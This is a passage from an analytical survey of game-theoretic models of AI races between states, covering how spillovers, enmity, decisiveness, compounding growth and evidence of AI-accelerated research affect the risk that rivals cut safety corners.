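For a single innovation, spillovers make rivals more patient by raising the value of second place, as the examples so far suggest. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied a leading firm that can adopt a series of cost-saving innovations. Its followers cannot innovate, but their costs drift toward the leader's at a steady rate. If the firms compete on price, faster imitation can make the leader adopt the next innovation sooner, because the lead from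 the previous one wears off more quickly. This holds only up to a point, and faster imitation never increases the total number of innovations the leader adopts.

A small example based on their formulas shows that the result depends on how the firms compete. Suppose the number of units customers buy is 10 minus the price, and the leader can cut its cost per unit from 4 to 3. If the follower's cost is 6, the cut raises the leader's profit by 4, whether the firms compete on price or on the quantity they produce. If imitation has already lowered the follower's cost to 5, the cut raises the leader's profit by 5 under price competition but only 3.6 under quantity competition. Under price competition, the leader must lower its price to keep the follower out, so it sells more units and saves money on each. Under quantity competition, it loses sales to the follower, so it saves on fewer units.

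A government that quickly loses its AI lead, for instance because its laboratories publish their findings, might therefore rush out its next system instead of relaxing. Whether it does depends on how much that system would improve its position once the rival has caught up.

Spillovers can also discourage safety research, although none of these models deals with it directly. In the deployment example above, let W be 100, and suppose that one state can pay for research that doubles the speed at which the risk falls, so that p(t) = exp(−0.6t). The state can keep the results to itself, or they can spill over to its rival.

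| | State's gain if it keeps the results | Risk at first move | State's gain if the rival gets them too | Risk at first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place worth 20 | 15.4 | 64% | 0.4 | 80% |
| Second place worth 80 | 13.4 | 8% | 8.8 | 20% |

In the upper row, safety research that only one state can use is worth up to 15.4 to that state, but research that also reaches its rival is worth next to nothing. When both have the results, the first move still comes when 1 − p equals L/W. The two states reach the same 80% risk in half the time, so the research makes them faster but no safer. A lone state with the same research would deploy both earlier and more safely, after 4.3 years at a risk of 8%.

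The lower row is more favorable to sharing. Because second place is worth more, the states wait longer, and reaching the same level of safety sooner is worth 8.8 to each of them. If the research costs 12, neither will pay for it alone, although it would be worth 17.6 to them together. A state that could keep the results to itself would pay. Here, spillovers of capability thus make both states more cautious about deploying, while spillovers of safety findings leave each hoping that the other will do the research.

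The two states could avoid this problem by sharing the cost. *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) studies firms that agree to share a project's costs and results before they begin. Industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when the research would spill over anyway, when it is basic, and when the firms do not compete much in the market. Safety research may well meet the first two conditions, but rival governments that expect the leader's gains to compound are unlikely to meet the third.

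## 2013–2024: Races in which a disaster harms both sides

In most patent and adoption models, a rival that moves too fast mainly hurts itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which one team's haste can destroy the prize for everyone. The working paper became a journal article in 2016, and several later models of AI races build on it.

### Giving up safety for speed

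Each team starts with a capability, a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The word suggests hatred, but e also measures the prize gap. If first place is worth W, second place L, and a disaster costs D, then

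e = (W − L)/(W + D).

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. The winner's safety is then

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

The second team determines this level. To overtake a leader with safety s, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would do better by overtaking it, and the leader would lose its place.

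The table applies the formula to the five sets of prizes used to calculate tolerable risk in the first section. A lead of 0.05 equals the speed a team gains by raising its own risk of disaster by 5 percentage points.

| First (W) | Second (L) | Disaster (D) | Enmity (e) | Risk if the lead is 0.05 | Risk if the lead is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 0.10 | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 90% | 60% |
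| 300 | 0 | 100 | 0.75 | 93% | 73% |
| 300 | 280 | 100 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 45% | 0% |

With a lead of 0.05, the five cases rank in the same order as before. The risks are much higher than the 1% to 19% that a state would accept against a careful rival, because here each team cuts safety in response to the other's cuts. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. They also assume that a team can keep trading safety for speed at the same rate until disaster is certain. The percentages depend heavily on that assumption, so they are useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

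### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, in which teams know no team's capability, only their own, or every team's. When μ is higher, who wins depends more on differences in capability and less on cutting corners. Their formulas give the following average risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
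|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is likely to be reckless only if all the teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ rises. If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever its nearest rival is close behind, even if both are strong. In the last row, public knowledge makes the race safer because a leader that can see a gap of 0.5 or more takes no risk, whereas a team that knows only its own capability can never be that sure of its lead.

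Armstrong and colleagues defended the odd-looking assumption that developers don't know their own capability. They pointed out that AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. Developers can now compare their models on public tests, so the last two columns are closer to the present situation.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%. The effect can reverse when capabilities are secret and matter a lot, because more teams make it less likely that all of them are weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3% to 1.3%.

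Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams and building trust to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied another way to reduce it, in which AI developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the enmity is 0.5, the winner gives away half its prize, and the firms regard money going to those causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity then falls to 0.28. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

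The donation works by narrowing the prize gap. Bova and colleagues show that multiplying the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same factor does not change anyone's choice of safety, as long as the payoff from a disaster stays at 0. Growth that benefits every competitor in proportion would therefore not change the risk. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. That problem is worse between states, which have no higher court to enforce the promise.

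### Near and distant prizes

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes a single choice, so it cannot punish a rival for cutting corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) spreads the race over many rounds. A careful player needs N rounds to reach a prize B. A careless player moves k times as fast and saves the cost of precautions. In each round, the two split an income from the market, smaller than B, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes B, and players who finish together share it.

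A player that is careless throughout has a probability r of a setback in which it loses everything. In the basic model, the setback harms only that player. A supplement to the paper also covers shared risk, where the setback wipes out a careful rival's payoff too.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always being careful, never being careful, and reciprocity. A reciprocal player is careful in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Players tend to imitate whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Care spreads more easily than carelessness if it does better against an even mix of careful and careless rivals.

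When the prize is near, it matters far more than the income from each round. Two careless players split it k times as soon as two careful ones would, if no setback occurs. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so mutual care is better only if

r > 1 − 1/k.

Against an even mix of rivals, a careful player gets half the prize when it meets another careful player and nothing when it meets a careless one. A careless player gets the whole prize in the first case and half in the second. Care therefore spreads only if

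r > 1 − 1/(3k).

If careless players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, carelessness spreads even though both players would do better if both were careful. With five players, the upper threshold is 94%, because a single careless player can take the prize from all the careful ones.

Reciprocity does not help when the prize is near, because a reciprocal player is already behind by the time it sees its rival cutting corners. It can then match the rival's speed but never catch up, so it loses the whole prize. When the prize is distant, a player loses very little by being slow for one round, and its retaliation can reduce the rival's income for thousands of rounds.

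The next table shows how high the setback risk must be before care benefits players or spreads among them. Careless players again move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Each round, the market yields a payoff of 4 and precautions reduce a player's payoff by 1. No one else monitors the players.

| | Mutual care pays more than mutual haste | Unconditional care spreads | Reciprocal care spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
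| Near prize, private or shared risk | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| Distant prize, private risk | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| Distant prize, shared risk | 50% | 74% | 50% |

The 25% threshold in the second row overstates how much reciprocity helps. A reciprocal player that meets a careless one cuts corners from the second round on, but the basic model leaves out its risk of a setback from doing so. The shared-risk version includes that risk, and the threshold there is 50%. Reciprocity still makes a large difference in that version, since unconditional care needs a risk of 74% to spread.

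When the prize is near, sharing the risk of a disaster between both sides changes nothing, because a careful player that loses the race has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy. When the prize is distant, sharing the risk makes care less attractive, because a careful player also suffers from its rival's setback.

A larger prize has much the same effect as a nearer one, because only the prize per round, B/N, is compared with the market income. With a shared risk of 60%, reciprocal care spreads if B/N is below about 0.5. A prize of 10,000 must then be at least 20,000 rounds away, and a prize of 20,000 at least 40,000. A government that expects AI to speed up AI research may believe both that the prize is larger and that fewer rounds remain, and each belief makes it harder for reciprocity to keep the race safe.

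The same holds for monitoring. In Han and colleagues' model, careless players lose a round's income whenever they are detected. This deters them when the prize is distant, but when it is near, the thresholds do not depend on the chance of detection. To deter carelessness then, a penalty has to put the prize itself at risk.

Below the lowest threshold, players get higher payoffs when both rush than when both are careful, so punishing every careless player would lower their payoffs. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed letting players choose whether to promise to be careful and penalizing only those who break that promise. This argument counts only the racers' payoffs. If a disaster also harms people outside the race, rushing may be too dangerous even when it benefits both players,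 and those who made no promise could risk the disaster without penalty.

A shorter game based on this work later served as the starting point for the 2026 experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

### States that can wait and learn

A state can also make a technology safer by studying it longer before using it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A disaster harms both states. The laggard's behavior depends on its capability and its enmity toward the leader.

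The following simplified calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that the leader will wait until the technology is safe and then win. A laggard that also waits gets 1 − e. If it deploys early, it wins with probability v and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the leader wins after all. Early deployment pays if

e > d/(v + d).

A state level with its rival has an even chance of winning if both wait. It gives up more by gambling, so its enmity must be twice as high before the gamble is worthwhile.

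| | Chance of winning early (v) | Chance of disaster (d) | Deploys early if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak laggard | 3% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Capable laggard | 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Level rival | 30% | 10% | 0.50 |

At an enmity of 0.4, a capable laggard gambles but a level rival waits, so the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. At 0.6, a weak laggard stays out of the race but would deploy early if it drew level, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find both patterns. In Vickers's tug-of-war, effort was highest when the rivals were level. Once a laggard can gamble, the most dangerous gap may be one large enough to make it desperate but small enough to leave it a chance of winning.

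The calculation leaves out the leader's response. A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has a reason to be less careful too and deploy early, because winning first would end the race before the laggard could cause a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can lead to riskier deployment, an effect called risk compensation. If the capable laggard's enmity is only 0.2, it deploys early only when the chance of disaster is below 7.5%. At 10% it waits, but if researchers reduce the chance to 7%, it deploys, and the shared risk rises from zero to 7%. If its enmity were 0.5, it would deploy early even at 10%, so the same research would lower the shared risk by 3 percentage points.

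Risk compensation is thus mainly a problem where states have so far held back from using the riskiest systems. Where states already use them, safety research works as intended. A government that starts to expect compounding returns may begin using these systems. Safety research would then be less likely to backfire, but only because the government had already accepted the larger risk.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This narrows the prize gap by raising the value of second place. When being ahead is very valuable, however, the bargain can prevent a race only if the leader's lead is within a certain range.

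### When small leads decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs of *Racing to the Precipice* but add luck. The state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If its score is ahead by x, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mx)).

The decisiveness, m, measures how much a small lead improves a state's odds. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the better score always wins.

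Two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety of 2/(me) or 1, whichever is lower. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0% | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 33% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 80% | 89% |

When luck matters more than a small lead, even bitter rivals are careful, because cutting corners gains a state little and can still cause a disaster. When a small lead is nearly certain to win, moderate rivals behave almost as recklessly as bitter ones.

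Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also believe that decisiveness is high. Expecting compounding returns could therefore increase the risk both by raising the value of winning and by convincing governments that even a small lead will settle the race. That belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong, because states choose their level of safety based on the odds they think they face.

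Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn this may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners drastically. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than secret ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Secrecy is therefore not always safer, although *Racing to the Precipice* found that it was when enmity was high and capability mattered enough.

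Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its arsenal. However, when the Soviets openly demonstrated their progress with the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States sped up its delayed satellite program and launched its own four months later.

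Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take to build. It spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the test.

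These cases fit the model but cannot test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile case is also an imperfect match, since it mainly shows how many weapons the United States built and gives little evidence of how much safety it gave up to build them faster. The atomic bomb is a better match, because the same scientists had to weigh the risk of a shared disaster against the fear that Germany would build one first.

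So far the model has counted only the winner's safety, but a loser may also run dangerous tests before the race is over. Suppose both states contribute equally to overall safety, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is 0.9. Each then chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's choice counted, unless it had more than enough incentive to choose full safety. States choose less because caution slows them as much as before but now brings them only part of the benefit.

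In the second extension, some states mind a disaster less than others. These states choose less safety, and their rivals respond by cutting safety too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to care less about disasters than democracies, based on evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. If so, a democracy would be less careful in a race against an autocracy than against another democracy. That evidence may not apply to AI, but the effect would occur whenever one government minds a disaster less than its rival does, whatever the reason for the difference.

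### A prize set in advance

As in the patent races, the prize in all of these models is a fixed number. Han and colleagues call it B, and the others use a fixed level of enmity to set the difference between winning and losing. Players in Han's game earn income before the race ends, but that income does not grow from round to round or make later rounds faster. These models can therefore represent compounding returns only as a larger prize, chosen before the race begins.

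In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, raising the value of first place can greatly increase the risk of disaster. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 80, and a disaster is worth −100, enmity is 0.10. If a government comes to believe that first place is worth 300 and the other values stay the same, enmity rises to 0.55. With a lead of 0.05, this raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 91%.

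The winner's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. Expecting returns to compound raises e and makes the race more dangerous, but once they have compounded, the wider lead makes it safer. If e rises from 0.50 to 0.75 while the lead is 0.05, safety falls from 0.10 to 0.07. If early gains then widen the lead to 0.2, safety rises to 0.27. The race would therefore be most dangerous at the start, when governments already expect a lead to grow but nobody has a large one yet. Raising e alone cannot show this sequence, because the model by Armstrong and colleagues keeps each team's capability fixed.

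Later models changed other parts of the race first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) still subtracts a fixed amount, the winner's advantage, from the loser's payoff, but it adds the option of a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every date, so capability builds up and can outpace safety. Neither change settles how fast a lead in AI actually grows or how much of the gain the leader can keep.

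## 2025 to early 2026: The claim that AI gains compound and widen a national lead

People who think AI favors whoever gets ahead usually combine three claims: AI speeds up AI research, it speeds up economic growth, and the leading country keeps and widens its lead. The third claim matters most for the prize gap, but it doesn't follow from the first two, because AI may speed up research and growth in rival countries just as much.

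### From a head start to a growing lead

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one year apart. If output compounds at a constant 10% a year in both, the leader's output is always 1.1 times the follower's.

Now suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so a country that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate. This is called hyperbolic growth. If the leader starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 10%, its output after t years is 10/(10 − t). The follower has what the leader had a year earlier, 10/(11 − t), so the ratio between them is

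(11 − t)/(10 − t).

The last column of the table shows the tolerable risk, calculated from this ratio with the first section's formula. The calculation treats the two outputs as the values of first and second place. It assumes that the loss from a disaster equals the value of first place and, as before, that cutting corners raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

| Years from the start | Leader's yearly growth rate | Leader's output divided by follower's | Added risk worth taking, up to |
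|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 9 | 100% | 2 | 5.4% |
| 9.9 | 1,000% | 11 | 10.5% |

The follower stays one year behind throughout, but a one-year lag comes to mean a larger gap. In this example, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's equals 1 plus the product of the leader's growth rate and the lag in years. With a growth rate of 100% and a lag of one year, the ratio is 2.

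The formula gives infinite output in year 10, which is impossible. Shortages of energy and raw materials, and the time needed to build factories and test designs, would slow growth before then. If the growth rate stops rising at 100% a year, the ratio settles at 2.7. If growth later falls to 10%, the ratio returns to 1.1, because the follower has the same boom a year later. A temporary boom therefore leaves a lasting advantage only if the leader uses it to change the follower's path, for example by cutting off supplies or claiming resources that both countries need.

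The result also depends on how strongly growth responds to output. If output must quadruple before the growth rate doubles, the ratio after 9.9 years is 1.2 instead of 11.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson considers the same kind of growth in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without any aggression toward other countries. That would give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough for world domination.

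Davidson's main argument is that a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but could once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. The new workers would produce still more output, so growth would accelerate, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

Davidson applies the same formula to countries of different sizes. If the larger country starts out growing at 10% a year, a country half its size starts at 5%. The larger economy is then three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times its size after nine. One country would end up with nearly all of world output only if growth became fast enough to double output every couple of years. Davidson thinks labor and infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

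One of several objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the unit that grows is a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded as one bloc and started at 10% growth, the American share would fall to 17% after five years and to under 5% after nine, according to the formula. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

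No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. In Davidson's example, a sudden break reduces everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leading country might still accept that loss, because an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

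Another objection is that outgrowing the rest sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy technology the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the 20th century. He says that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology, because AI is worth most in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI would therefore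 show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there.

To stop this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports. A small group that seized power in the United States could also carry out such an effort.

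If Davidson is right, whether a lead compounds depends on policy as well as technology. The models in earlier sections suggest that a leader that blocks copying makes second place worth less, which gives its rival a stronger reason to cut corners before the gap becomes too wide. Davidson does not discuss this drawback.

### How fast followers can copy

A commenter on the essay thought Davidson had overestimated how much copying would help rivals. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, the commenter argued, but AI would speed up the leader's research. If AI made progress 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. A new product would be obsolete by the time a rival's engineers had taken it apart and learned to make it. The commenter also expected leaks to stop once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets.

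Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because copiers start with more clues. He was assuming followers with AI almost as good as the leader's, while the reader was thinking of followers with far weaker AI. Davidson then accepted that a follower six months behind might be too slow during the fastest period, but said it could catch up afterward if industry still had years of growth ahead.

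In the growth formula, the leader's advantage depends on its growth rate multiplied by the lag, which is the time the follower takes to copy it. If copying takes a year and the leader's annual growth rate rises from 10% to 1,000%, the leader's output rises from 1.1 to 11 times the follower's. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the lag shrinks to less than four days and the ratio stays at 1.1. A lead therefore compounds only if progress speeds up more than copying does. A model from November 2026 includes an explicit equation for how the follower learns from the leader.

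The Forethought essay also describes a way to keep a lead after growth slows. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could harness the rest would have vastly more energy than all others combined. A country that temporarily produced 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them even if rivals later matched its technology. A country with 60% of output might even claim more than 90% if being first allowed it to take nearly everything, though Davidson leaves open whether it would.

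He considers it unlikely, but not absurd, that a single company could outgrow the world. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with his estimate of about $400 trillion for the rest of the world. However, he estimated that physical capital would at first take about a year to double, so the company's capital would not even double in nine months.

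### What the White House report claims

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' January 2026 report on AI and the "Great Divergence" is more cautious than its title suggests. It collects others' forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, which range from a gain of about 1% to one of more than 45%, but makes no growth forecast of its own.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, is near the bottom of the range. Goldman Sachs expects 7% over the same period. In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues expect 20% to 45%, or 1.8% to 3.8% a year.

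The "more than 45%" figure comes from a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task. It is an annual growth rate, and growing by 45% each year would multiply output by 41 in a decade. The other estimates describe an economy that ends up somewhat larger than it would have been without AI. The council says that AI able to do everything people can do would bring explosive growth, but it mostly leaves that case out of its analysis.

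The report discusses whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence without reaching a clear answer, but it does show that the United States is ahead on most measures. American companies invested $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion of private investment in China, although the report also cites an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the computing capacity in a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's large AI clusters.

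These figures measure the size of a lead at one time. They don't show that the lead compounds, and the report doesn't claim that it does. Divergence also doesn't require a compounding lead. Countries that adopt AI could pull away from those that don't, even if the leader had no lasting advantage over the country in second place. The Industrial Revolution was a divergence of this kind.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

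The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

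METR (2026) had earlier tried to infer the effect from the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produce, which had grown eightfold. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then under one standard economic model each researcher's output grows by a factor of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old. Progress may also speed up less than researchers do, because experiments need computing power too.

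METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. In January, the White House report had still cited a doubling time of seven months, the average over six years.

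A shorter doubling time could mean that AI is speeding up AI research, but it could also have other causes. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, because these suit reinforcement learning, a training method.

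The trend seems solid. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear that these tasks resemble research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

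Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, its returns compound only if the speed keeps rising. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, and each doubling of AI's capability doubles the amount of research it does per month. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If each takes three times as much research as the last, each also takes 50% longer, and progress slows.

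Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looked for evidence of which case is closer to the truth. He found that better AI had added much more research labor than he expected, and that this labor had roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power. That counts against the view of some economists that such a shortage would cancel most of the gain. But a shortage could still do so later, and Davidson wrote that things "could go either way." Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

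### Small gains in the wider economy

AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending on data centers. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that this spending has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the stock market boom is included. The effect is small because most of the money buys imported equipment. Furman, who once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

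The council's own report had been more optimistic. It found that AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and said this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts. It does not, because the 1.3% measures spending, while the low forecasts by Acemoglu and others concern productivity. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also find only a small effect on productivity. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

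Feng (2026), in the Chinese-language article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported that Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year and rejects the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. If output grew at a steady 2.5%, a country one year ahead would produce only 2.5% more than its follower.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest why AI might progress rapidly alongside such slow growth. They think AI could transform society, but expect how quickly people and organizations change to limit its effects more than the technology does. If so, a country with slightly older models could gain more from AI than the leader by putting them to use sooner.

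Small gains so far are weak evidence against later acceleration. According to the White House report, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. Hyperbolic growth also looks ordinary at first. In the two-country example, the leader's growth rate rises only from 10% to 12.5% in the first two years, a change that normal economic fluctuations could easily hide.

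### How far behind the followers are

For a government deciding how much risk to take, the lag matters as much as the growth rate. The White House report calls the gap between countries' best models "relatively small", citing a Microsoft estimate from November 2025. In that estimate, only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. China ranked higher, so its lag was presumably shorter. The estimate covers only model quality, and a country can be close behind in models but far behind in chips or in the use of AI.

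An 11-month lag leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, the leading country's models can handle tasks three times as long as the follower's can. If they double every 3.6 months, the tasks are more than eight times as long. The leader's advantage has compounded even though the follower is still 11 months behind. But a task eight times as long is not necessarily worth eight times as much, and a follower that learns from the leader may shorten its lag as progress speeds up. Microsoft's estimate is for a single date, so it doesn't measure whether the lag is shrinking.

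METR's results could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other companies. METR measured an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggests other explanations, such as earlier scores that understated how good Anthropic's models were. Anthropic's main competitors are also American, so a widening gap between companies would not by itself mean a widening gap between countries.

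Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently believes rivals could use its findings to catch up. A government that expects a lead to compound has to assume that its companies can keep such secrets.

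## Late 2025 to mid-2026: Whether the threat of catastrophe restrains rival states

A government may expect its lead in AI to compound and also believe that haste could end in a catastrophe for both sides. Abraham and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, conclude that the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe can make such a government slow down. David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Their algebra is nearly the same, and they differ mainly over what a state should expect its rival to do.

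### A cost that counts only against a careful rival

In the RAND model, both states bear the cost c if either accelerates. The table gives a state's expected payoff using the first section's numbers: 100 for first place, 0 for second, and a 30% chance that a careful state beats a hasty one.

| Shared cost (c) | Both careful | Hasty alone | Careful alone | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
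| 30 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
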